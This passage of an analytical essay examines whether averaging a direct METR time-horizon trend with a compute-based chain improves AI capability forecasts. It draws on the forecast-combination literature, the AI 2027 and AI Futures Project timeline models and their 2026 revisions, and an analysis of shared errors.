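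|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.30 | 50% |
| 0 | 1.73 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 1.17 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 3% |

If the two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated, their average is more accurate than the better forecast even when the other's RMSE is 70% higher. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging helps only when the two RMSEs are within about 5% of each other, and it lowers RMSE by at most 3%.

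In the output index example, *k* is 1.77. That is above the limit even for uncorrelated errors, and these errors were positively related, so the equal average had to lose. (Those forecasts were biased. The test still works if *r* is the average product of the two errors divided by the product of the RMSEs.)

When two forecasts tend to err in opposite directions, averaging them cancels some of the error, but this doesn't always make up for one forecast being poor. The Economics Network's *Forecast Combination*, a teaching guide, uses forecasts with error variances of 2 and 12 and a correlation of −0.6. The best weights, about 0.75 and 0.25, reduce the error variance to 0.77. Equal weights would give 2.03, slightly worse than using the better forecast alone.

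For AI, the errors Pimpale and colleagues found for training compute and release date give a *k* of about 1.05 on the one-step route, 1.28 through PC-1 and 2.07 through Elo ratings. An average would have beaten the better predictor if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.90 on the one-step route, or below about 0.53 through PC-1. Through Elo ratings, it would have done so only if the errors tended to go in opposite directions.

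### The record of simple averages

In practice, averaging forecasts has worked well in many fields. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works and called the results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts improves accuracy, whether they come from judgement, economic models or extrapolation. He also found that simple methods often did about as well as complex ones. However, he intended the review as a catalogue, not a critical assessment, and researchers may be less likely to publish combinations that fail.

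One of the larger tests in his review is the M-competition of 1982, in which researchers applied many extrapolation methods to 1,001 economic time series. They also tried two ways of combining the methods, and both did well, but the simple average did better. It also performed well on most types of series, which matters to a forecaster who does not know in advance which method suits the data.

Two forecasts may be enough to get much of the benefit. Clemen cites one study that recommends consulting 6 to 20 forecasters, and another, by Libby and Blashfield, in which most of the improvement came from combining the first two or three.

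Stock and Watson (2001) compared 49 forecasting methods on a large number of US macroeconomic series. Elliott (2011) reports in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* that combining the methods beat relying on individual ones, and that the mean and the median of the forecasts worked best.

Elliott also compared equal weights with the weights from Bates and Granger's formula. He used forecasts of US economic growth since 1980 from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey whose members change over time. He formed every group of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common, which gave 9,015 groups. For each group, he estimated the best weights on the first two-thirds of the quarters and tested them on the rest.

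The formula's weights always did at least as well as equal weights on the quarters used to estimate them, as they must. On the later quarters, the plain average did better in more than half of the groups, often by a large margin. The groups share many members and quarters, so they are far from 9,015 independent tests. But the important result is the reversal, which shows that weights can fit the past well and still predict poorly.

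Later work found similar results. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2013 study by Genre and colleagues that tried many weighting schemes on the European survey of professional forecasters. Few schemes beat the simple average for economic growth and unemployment. In the M4 competition, a successor to the M-competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. These are strong results for methods that estimate no weights.

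### Why estimated weights disappoint

Equal weights often forecast more accurately than the best-weight formula, even though the formula uses information about accuracy and correlation that equal weights ignore. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes it to estimation error. The formula gives the best weight only if the forecaster knows *s*₁, *s*₂ and *r*, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate them from a limited number of past errors.

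The MSE curve shows how much this matters. Moving the weight away from *w*\* raises the MSE by

(*w* − *w*\*)² × *D*

where *D* is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, *s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁ *s*₂. Equal weights always miss *w*\* by the same distance. An estimated weight misses by a random amount, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other.

Claeskens and colleagues calculate how much this randomness raises the expected MSE. If the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts and correct on average, the increase is the weight's variance times *D*. The increase from using equal weights is also proportional to *D*, so *D* cancels from the comparison. Equal weights therefore give a lower expected MSE whenever the standard error of the estimated weight is larger than the distance between *w*\* and one half.

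A rough calculation shows how many past forecasts it takes to do better than equal weights. Clements notes that estimating the weight is the same as regressing one forecast's error on the difference between the two errors. The usual large-sample formula for the precision of a regression slope then gives a break-even number of

*n* ≈ 4*k*² (1 − *r*²) / (*k*² − 1)²

When *r* is 0.5, estimated weights need about 11 past errors from each forecast to do as well as equal weights if *k* is 1.3, and about 82 if *k* is 1.1. When the forecasts are close in accuracy, the best weight is close to one half, and it takes a long record to estimate the small difference from one half. These numbers are optimistic because they assume independent errors and unchanging accuracy.

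Estimating the weights from the same data as the forecasts can also bias the combination, even if neither forecast is biased. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination may even do worse than the individual forecasts, which can't happen when the forecaster knows the true best weight.

They tested the theory on simulated series in which each value depends on the previous two. One forecast used only the latest value and the other only the value before it. They estimated the formula's weights from 30 observations and repeated each setting a million times. In the first group of settings, the two forecasts were about equally accurate, and the estimated weights gave an error variance roughly 3–4% higher than equal weights did.

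The accuracies differed more in the second group. The largest gain came when the formula put about 19% of the weight on one forecast and 81% on the other, which made the error variance about 15% lower than with equal weights. But the formula's weights still did worse than equal weights in seven of the group's 13 settings.

Claeskens and colleagues also tried simpler weights, calculated from each forecast's MSE with the correlation set to zero. These beat equal weights in ten of the same 13 settings and lost by less than half a percent in the other three. They are never negative, even when a negative weight would help, but they avoid the large errors that a wrong correlation can cause. Smith and Wallis recommend them over the full formula for anyone who estimates weights, which agrees with what Newbold and Granger found on real data in 1974.

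Elliott adds that estimation error is only part of the explanation. Estimation error can cancel the gain from better weights only if that gain is small. For two forecasts with *k* at 1.1 and *r* at 0.5, the plain average has an MSE about 1% above the lowest possible. With *k* at 1.3, the difference is 9%.

Elliott's survey data suggest that small gains are normal in economics. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, and few had a correlation below 0.4. Most pairs also had similar error variances. The correlations are high partly because the same unforeseen events affect all forecasters, and the variances may be similar because poor forecasters stop taking part. Elliott shows that when many forecasts share a common error, the error variances of the plain average and the best combination both approach the variance of that shared error, because neither can remove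 it.

The puzzle can also be overstated. Smith and Wallis found that the simple average's advantage in one of Stock and Watson's comparisons was too small to matter in practice. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* points to the low power of the tests researchers use to compare combinations, and argues that more efficient estimation avoids this problem. Its example uses daily financial returns, which provide far more data than AI forecasters have.

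### Where weights or selection won

Equal weights aren't always the most accurate. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in a paper also called *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights. Two were more accurate overall than both the individual methods and the simple average. Clemen, summarizing this work, says it is usually better to ignore the correlations. This agrees with the simulation, in which the weights that ignored correlation did well.

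Timmermann noted in a 2006 review that shrinkage, which pulls estimated weights part of the way towards equality, can also beat plain averaging. Elliott proposes a method that uses equal weights when the likely gain from other weights is small and moves towards the best weights when that gain is large. He reports that it appears to work well on the survey data.

The average itself sometimes needs correcting. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, develops an argument that Granger made in 1989. Suppose each forecaster uses some information that everyone has and some that nobody else has. An average of *N* forecasts gives full weight to the common information but only 1/*N* of the proper weight to each forecaster's own. With two forecasts, each forecaster's private information gets half the weight it should.

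Wallis cites a study by Crowe that tested a correction for this on forecasts of economic growth. Crowe estimated the correction on data for 38 countries from 1989 to 2006. In 2007 and 2008, it would have reduced the RMSE of the average forecast by about 5%.

The same problem affects an average of a direct trend and a compute chain, because only the chain uses plans for future compute. In the earlier example where compute growth halves, the trend gives 16 hours after two years and the chain gives 4. Their equal average on the log scale is 8 hours, which includes only half of the slowdown the chain predicts. This forecast is too high if the compute plans and the elasticity are reliable, but it may be sensible if they are doubtful. Equal weights give 8 hours however good the evidence for a slowdown is.

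### What AI forecasting lacks

Most of the evidence for simple averages comes from combining many more forecasts than the two considered here. Stock and Watson had 49 methods, and Elliott's survey had 256 forecasters. With that many, individual mistakes partly cancel and extreme forecasts have little effect on the median. With two forecasts, the median is the same as the mean, so an error in either one always moves the result by half that error. A forecaster could add more compute chains and trend lines, but Wang and colleagues warn that combining forecasts is unlikely to help much when they use similar methods and largely the same data.

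The economic studies also had long records. The M-competition had 1,001 series, and even the shortest records in Elliott's test covered 15 quarters. AI forecasters have only a few years of horizon measurements, on task suites that changed during that time, and very few dated forecasts from both methods. This shortage is a strong argument against estimating the weights, but it does not show that equal weights beat the better forecast. Checking whether *k*² + 2*rk* is below 3 would require the same missing record.

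Even a longer record might not show which weights are best. While compute grows steadily, a compute-based forecast calibrated on past horizons nearly matches the direct trend forecast, so the gap *D* between them is close to zero and the data reveal almost nothing about the best weights. The weights matter only when compute growth changes, and by then the two forecasts' past errors may be a poor guide to choosing them.

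The airline forecasts also looked only one month ahead, and the output index forecasts one year, whereas AI forecasters often want to know about capabilities several years away. Errors in the slope have more time to grow over that range. If compute growth slows and the trend doesn't capture the slowdown, *k* rises each year and can pass the limit beyond which averaging no longer helps.

AI forecasters also can't assume that their forecasts are about equally accurate. The worst forecasters gradually drop out of a professional survey, but no similar process has removed bad compute chains. Chains that need a separate estimate of algorithmic progress can differ by more than two doublings after two years because of that estimate alone.

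These gaps weaken the claim that an average will beat the better forecast. They matter less for another reason to average, which is that a forecaster choosing between the two may pick the worse one. The average's MSE is never higher than the worse forecast's MSE or the expected MSE of choosing by a coin toss.

Suppose one forecast's RMSE is 1.3 times the other's and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The average's MSE is then about 26% higher than the better forecast's, while the worse forecast's MSE is 69% higher. To minimise expected squared error, a forecaster should choose one forecast over the average only if the chance of picking the better one is above about 63%. If the correlation is 0.5, the average is about as accurate as the better forecast, so choosing one makes sense only if the forecaster is almost certain which is better.

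## The case for one model that contains both

Averaging combines only the final numbers from the two forecasts, not the evidence behind them. If both the past trend and the plans for future compute are informative, a forecaster could use them in one model that produces a single forecast. That model could then adjust the forecast fully for a well-documented compute slowdown and only slightly for a doubtful one.

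### Testing whether one forecast is redundant

Economists have a test for whether a second forecast is worth keeping. One forecast *encompasses* another when the second adds no useful information to it. Chong and Hendry (1986) introduced the test, which in its usual form regresses past outcomes on both forecasts:

outcome = *a* + *b*₁ × (first forecast) + *b*₂ × (second forecast) + error

The first forecast encompasses the second if *a* is 0, *b*₁ is 1 and *b*₂ is 0. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ both differ from 0, each forecast contains information the other lacks. Bates and Granger would then combine the forecasts, but researchers in the encompassing tradition conclude that both models are incomplete and look for a better one.

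A less accurate forecast can still add useful information to a more accurate one. If its RMSE is 25% higher, for example, the best-weight formula gives it a positive weight when the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is below 0.8, and zero weight at 0.8.

The test needs plenty of data, as the invented errors in the first section's table show. Suppose the regression has no constant and its weights must add up to one. When the chain and the trend miss in opposite directions, the trend's weight is 0.42 with a standard error of 0.07, so the trend is clearly useful. When their misses are similar, its weight is −0.5 with a standard error of 0.87, which is compatible with zero but also with a large positive weight. With four observations, a weight near zero may mean that the forecast is redundant or only that there is too little data.

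AI forecasters have the same problem. In theory, though, a compute chain calibrated on past horizons should encompass the direct trend, because the trend is the special case in which the inputs keep growing at their old rates. This is a good argument for using a single model if that model is correct.

### Combining information or combining forecasts

Diebold (1989) tried to reconcile the two traditions. He argued that combining the information behind two forecasts is better in principle than combining the forecasts themselves. But a forecaster with a deadline may not have time to find a model that uses all the information properly, and combining the forecasts is then a sensible second best.

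Even a correct model can forecast badly if the forecaster has to estimate too many coefficients. By the usual large-sample approximation, estimating each coefficient in a regression raises the expected squared error by about 1/*n* of the unexplained variance, where *n* is the number of observations. With data on 12 frontier models, estimating six coefficients would add about half of the unexplained variance, and the true increase is larger in so small a sample. A new input improves the forecast only if it reduces the expected error by more than estimating its coefficient adds.

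Huang and Lee (2010) studied this trade-off in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?* They showed that a combination of small models, each using part of the data, can beat one large model even when the large model has the correct form. When they forecast the equity premium, the extra return on shares over a safe investment, combinations with nearly equal weights generally did best. Share returns are hard to predict, which favours simple methods, so the result may not carry over to the time horizon, which has a strong trend.

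Elliott and Liao (2025), a revised version of Elliott's paper on averaging, assumes that no forecaster knows the correct model. It looks at forecasts with similar accuracy and positively correlated errors, and finds the cases where equal weights fall furthest short of the best weights. In those cases, the best weights drop some forecasts and average the rest. So encompassing can be useful even to someone who prefers averages, because it helps them decide which forecasts to include.

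### The two methods behind *AI 2027*

The main attempt to combine trend and compute in one model of AI progress grew out of a supplement to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The supplement used two methods to forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of a leading AI company's programmers far faster and in many copies.

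The first method, *time horizon extension*, extended METR's 80% horizon to the level a superhuman coder would need. One forecaster put this level at 10 years and another at 1.5 months, a gap of more than six doublings. The second, *benchmarks and gaps*, began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then extended the time horizon to a lower threshold and added estimates of the time needed to overcome the remaining obstacles, such as handling much larger codebases. In both methods, progress also sped up as AI began to help with research.

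The two forecasts shared the horizon step and the research speed-up, so an error in either component would have affected both forecasts. They were not a direct trend paired with a compute chain.

The story's dates did not come directly from these calculations. Lifland, one of the forecasters, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team finished the timelines forecast fairly late and used it mainly to explain its reasoning, because moving the story to another year would have taken a lot of work. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

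### What a critic found in the code

In 2025 a computational physicist worked through the supplement and its code and published a long critique. His main target was the "superexponential" version of the horizon trend, to which the forecasters gave about 40% probability. In it, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is

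4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months

As *n* grows, this approaches 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters put no uncertainty on the 10% figure, although the result depended heavily on it.

He also ran the research speed-up backwards in time, which implied that AI had accelerated research since 2022 by far more than the 3–30% one of the forecasters had estimated. The simulation never used the supplement's fitted curve for RE-Bench scores, because the forecasters entered their own dates for that step.

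He fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable values, and both fit about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. His broader point is that the data could not show which curve was right. This applies to any model of this kind, and adding more parts would not change it.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, acknowledged several of the mistakes and awarded the critic $500. He still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and challenged others to produce a better model. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median, but later edited the reply to say it plausibly would.

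### How the AI Futures Model works

The replacement came in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a single model that contains both kinds of evidence. Its first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Relate METR's time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time.
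2. Choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and read off the effective compute that goes with it.
3. Project training compute, experimental compute and the number of human researchers, allowing their growth to slow.
4. Calculate how fast these inputs, together with AI labour, improve the algorithms.
5. Let more capable AI speed up the research, which raises effective compute and makes the next AI more capable still.

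The forecasters repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which gives a probability distribution over dates. Later stages of the model cover AI that can choose research directions as well as write code.

Step 5 is the main addition to the compute chain described earlier, and it makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on capability. The path bends down when compute growth slows and up when AI contributes to research. The default settings also include a separate upward bend, because the team argues that an AI that outperforms people at every task length would have an infinite horizon.

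With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old horizon method had put it in January 2027 with superexponential growth, or September 2028 with exponential growth. The team attributed the five-year difference from the earlier of these dates to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Updated settings, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |
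| Smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The last two rows support the case for a single model. Better information about inputs moved the forecast by about two years, and a trend over calendar time could not have taken that information into account. The second row is less reassuring, because the team had ignored diminishing returns to software research and made a coding error, both in the part of the model that covers AI's effect on research. The team says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

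The model is also limited by the shortage of data. The team bases only some of its settings on measurements and guesses the rest intuitively. This avoids estimating many coefficients from a few AI models, but it replaces estimation error with errors of judgement.

### Adjustments by judgement

Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo adopted the model's date as his own. With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030, but his own forecast was mid-2032, mainly because he thought the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, moving its superhuman coder date from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had. He also suspected that a shortage of training data would slow progress, which the model does not represent separately. He widened the range as well, moving the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

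Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030. He trusted the model more than any other single method, but he gave some weight to his intuition that the milestone was less than five years away and to a simple extrapolation of AI companies' revenue, which pointed to the early 2030s.

So both men still combined forecasts informally after building one model. That is reasonable when the model leaves things out, but it makes the final date harder to test. If Lifland's median turns out too late, the cause could be the horizon trend, the compute projection or the year and a half he added by hand.

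### The revisions of 2026

The forecasts then moved earlier three times in a year.

| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

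The April change followed METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 and strong results from new models. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, this second change alone brings the milestone forward by about half a year.

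The August revision combined forecasts inside the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time horizon had serious weaknesses as a guide to when coding would be automated, because nobody knew which horizon automation required. They added two alternatives, AI company revenue and *coding uplift*, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

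In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, meaning engineers worked twice as fast, and assumed the excess over 1 doubled every five months. An Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

Each forecaster ran the full model with all three methods and combined the results using weights he chose, with the most weight on uplift. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But all three methods estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They rely on largely the same projection of how fast effective compute will grow, so their agreement is little evidence that the projection is right. The AI Futures Project also acknowledged that the forecasters might have unconsciously chosen values that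 fitted their existing views.

Sharing a model did not make the forecasters agree either. In August their medians were still more than two years apart, and Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030 while Lifland's was October 2070. When a reader raised this in the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning.

In November, METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, had implied less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by then.

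The team responded by *filtering* its simulations, keeping only those that matched the new estimate. These gave a median of February 2027 for a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. When the team also required the simulations to match a smaller effect in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth.

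Filtering is a standard way to update a model, but here it relied on a small set of simulations that the forecasters had recently thought unlikely. If the model's structure was wrong, the remaining simulations have the same flaw. The team looked for reasons the model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

Outside commentators were more cautious. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's redacted report was "missing too much". A model that relies so heavily on one estimate has the same weaknesses as that estimate.

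### What a single date hides

Very different rates of compute and algorithmic growth can produce the same forecast. In the first section's example, effective compute doubles four times a year, with two doublings from training compute and two from better algorithms, and the horizon reaches 16 hours in two years. Suppose compute growth falls to one doubling a year while AI assistance raises algorithmic growth to three. Effective compute still doubles four times a year, so the forecast is still 16 hours.

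A reader who sees only "16 hours" can't tell whether nothing has changed or two large changes have cancelled out. In the second case, the forecast depends on AI assistance continuing to make up for the lost compute. If it doesn't, the horizon reaches only 8 hours. Separate forecasts of 16 hours from the trend and 8 hours from a chain without the feedback would have made this dependence obvious.

Some settings in the real model have effects just as large. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that replacing superexponential horizon growth with exponential growth moved his Automated Coder date from 2029 to 2034. Exponential growth with the recent four-month doubling time gave 2030. The published median doesn't show this five-year range, although the probability distribution around it is wide. Readers can change the settings on the project's website, but they have to know which ones matter.

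A forecaster can keep the single model and still show the disagreement by publishing three runs. The first would reproduce the direct trend by holding input growth at its past rates and leaving out any extra help from AI with research. The second would use the projected compute, and the third would also include AI's extra help. Comparing the runs would show how far each assumption moves the date.

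The November revision came close to this by listing simple extrapolations next to the filtered model. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on how Lifland and colleagues treated uncertainty in the settings. Extending Anthropic's own figures for the share of its research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The filtered model gave February 2027, earlier than all of these, partly because only it let automation accelerate progress further.

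## How far the two forecasts share their errors

A second forecast helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the first. A direct trend and a compute chain for the same time horizon share some causes of error but not others. The more causes they share, the less averaging them can reduce the error, and the less their agreement should reassure a forecaster.

### A small model of the errors

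A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. It measures errors in doublings of the horizon at one target date and has three causes of error:

- *a* is the effect of an unexpected change in algorithmic progress. Both forecasts assume that algorithms keep improving at about the old rate, so both miss it.
- *c* is the effect of an unexpected change in compute growth, including any change in algorithmic progress that follows because researchers have more or less compute for experiments. Only the direct trend misses it, because for now the chain uses the correct compute path.
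- *u* is the error in the chain's own parameters, such as the elasticity. The direct trend doesn't use them.

The two forecast errors are then

error of the direct trend = *a* + *c*

error of the chain = *a* + *u*

Suppose that each term is zero on average and independent of the other two. With weight *w* on the direct trend and 1 − *w* on the chain, the combined error is

*a* + *wc* + (1 − *w*)*u*

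All of *a* remains because the weights add up to one. Squaring and averaging gives

MSE = var(*a*) + *w*² var(*c*) + (1 − *w*)² var(*u*)

The lowest point is where the slope is zero, at 2*w* var(*c*) = 2(1 − *w*) var(*u*). The best weight on the direct trend is therefore

*w*\* = var(*u*) / (var(*u*) + var(*c*))

and the MSE that remains is

var(*a*) + var(*u*) var(*c*) / (var(*u*) + var(*c*))

The best weight does not depend on the variance of the shared error. If algorithmic surprises turned out to be twice as large as forecasters had thought, both forecasts would be less reliable, but the best weight would stay the same. The shared variance is added in full to the MSE of the combined forecast, and no choice of weights reduces it.

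With all three variances at 1, each forecast has an MSE of 2 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weights are equal, and the average has an MSE of 1.5, so the RMSE falls by 13%. If the two forecasts were just as accurate but their errors were independent, the average's MSE would be 1 and the RMSE would fall by 29%.

A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will also publish a range that is too narrow. If the combined forecast is 100 hours and the errors are normally distributed, the 95% range would run from about 26 to 390 hours under independence, but it runs from about 19 to 530 hours with the shared error.

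The shared error also doesn't affect whether a plain average beats the better forecast. The average has an MSE of var(*a*) + (var(*c*) + var(*u*))/4, and the better forecast has an MSE of var(*a*) plus the smaller of the two separate variances. The average has the lower MSE whenever the larger separate variance is less than three times the smaller. This is consistent with the earlier finding that highly correlated forecasts must be almost equally accurate for averaging to help. A larger shared error raises the correlation but also brings the two RMSEs closer together, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

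A low correlation is not worth pursuing for its own sake either. If the chain's parameter variance rises from 1 to 4, the error correlation drops from 0.5 to about 0.32, but only because the chain is noisier. Even with the best weights, the combined MSE rises from 1.5 to 1.8.

### What a correlated pair is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed the cost of shared errors as a number of independent sources. Suppose that *J* forecasts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the correlation ρ. If one forecast has an MSE of *s*², the average of all *J* has an MSE of *s*²(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)/*J*. An average of *n* independent forecasts of the same quality has an MSE of *s*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

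*n* = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

For two forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, *n* is 2/1.5, or 1.33, so the second forecast adds a third as much as an independent one would. The table keeps both separate variances at 1 and changes only the shared variance.

| var(*a*) | Error correlation | Independent forecasts the pair is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.05 |

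Adding more forecasts of the same kind soon helps very little. As *J* grows, *n* approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a hundred trend lines and compute chains would be worth less than two independent forecasts. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper limits as "remarkably low".

Human experts often seem to be near the bottom of the table. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations between experts of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. If those figures hold for the experts' errors, a second economic modeller adds 2% to 10% of what an independent one would.

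Broomell and Budescu also modeled where such correlations come from. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of several cues and adds random error. Experts agree more when they weight the cues similarly, but the correlation between the cues is central. If two experts each rely on a single, different cue and use it without error, their judgments are exactly as correlated as the cues. A direct trend relies on the date and a compute chain relies on compute, which has risen over time for years. The two forecasts have therefore been less independent than their use of different data makes them seem.

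### When the chain does not have the right compute path

So far the chain has used the true future path of compute, which no forecaster has. A more realistic version splits the unexpected change *c* into a part *p* that the chain's compute forecast captures and a part *q* that it misses. The errors become

error of the direct trend = *a* + *p* + *q*

error of the chain = *a* + *q* + *u*

The missed part is now in the shared error, and the chain's only remaining advantage is *p*. By the same steps as before, the best weight on the direct trend is var(*u*) / (var(*u*) + var(*p*)). In the table, *a*, *c* and *u* each have a variance of 1, and *p* and *q* are independent. The direct trend's MSE is 2 throughout.

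| Share of var(*c*) that the chain captures | Chain's MSE | Error correlation | Best weight on the direct trend | Cut in RMSE compared with the direct trend alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4% |
| 25% | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1% |
| 0% | 3.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0% |

Most of the benefit of combining the forecasts disappears once the compute forecast misses half of the variance. When it captures none of the variance, the chain is the direct trend with extra noise and should get no weight. Weighting the two equally beats using the direct trend alone only while the chain captures more than a third of the variance.

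How much a real chain captures probably depends on the date being forecast. Orders for chips and data centres settle much of the compute path for the next year or two. Very little is settled for the mid-2030s, which are beyond OpenAI's own projection, so the chain's errors in compute may be almost the same as the trend's.

A compute forecast can also predict a change that doesn't happen. If the chain includes a slowdown in compute growth but compute keeps growing as before, the direct trend is right and the chain's error belongs in *u*.

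Another part of *u* comes from how developers divide their compute between training and experiments. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give a correction for changes in that split. Suppose experiments take 80% of research and development compute, and training compute begins to grow one doubling a year faster than experimental compute. With their estimates of the elasticity and of the returns to experiments, the horizon would initially grow about 0.28 doublings a year faster than the simple rule implies. If the split were even, the same shift would add only about 0.01 doublings a year. An outsider who sees only total compute can't tell which case applies.

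### Shared errors in real AI forecasts

Both forecasts usually predict the same measure, and most of the horizon data come from METR. If METR's tests put the frontier one doubling too low at the target date, both forecasts will appear one doubling too high. This adds the same amount to both errors, so it raises their correlation but doesn't change the best weights. A more serious problem is that the test tasks could stop representing useful work. Both forecasts could then match the measured horizon well and still be wrong about useful work, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

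A direct trend forecast of one capability measure and a compute-based forecast of another would probably still share much of their error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, fitted a line from its capability scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons on about 60% of the models both had covered, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. This suggests that the errors would overlap, but it doesn't show that the two measures' departures from trend are as closely related, because any two measures that both rise steeply will correlate strongly.

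The estimate of algorithmic progress is a less obvious link between the two forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates a model's capability score to its training compute *F*:

capability = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in compute, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. The first step is to estimate *k* separately within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models in one generation differ in size but share a training recipe, so *b* is the same for all of them. The estimates are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168.

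Once *k* is fixed, *b* is the part of a model's score that compute does not explain. Among frontier models, excluding those trained on a larger model's outputs, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Given the uncertainty in *k*, this factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 50.

This range hardly affects a compute-based forecast while compute grows steadily. The algorithmic rate is what remains of the capability trend after subtracting the effect of compute, so adding the two together returns the trend, whatever *k* is. The frontier score rose by 0.55 a year. Suppose that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, so that its natural logarithm rose by 1.5 a year. The table shows how two values of *k* would divide the 0.55 between compute and algorithms.

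| | *k* = 0.20 | *k* = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from compute | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Yearly gain from algorithms, as the remainder | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Forecast if compute growth continues | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Forecast if compute growth halves and algorithms keep their pace | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The two chains differ from the direct trend, or from each other, only in the last row. If benchmark flaws had inflated the 0.55, every forecast in the table would share that inflation, so the agreement in the third row would not be evidence that 0.55 is right.

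A forecaster could avoid this by measuring algorithmic progress separately from the capability trend, for example by training models with old and new methods on the same amount of compute. The chain would still miss future discoveries, though, and those may be the larger part of *a*.

Both forecasts can miss a change such as the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolated the frontier scores known at the start of September 2024 and found that this would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. A compute-based forecast that estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from the same earlier scores would not have accounted for the change either. The paper chose the start date to be as unfavourable to the extrapolation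 as possible, so this example doesn't show how often such errors occur. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is a second example.

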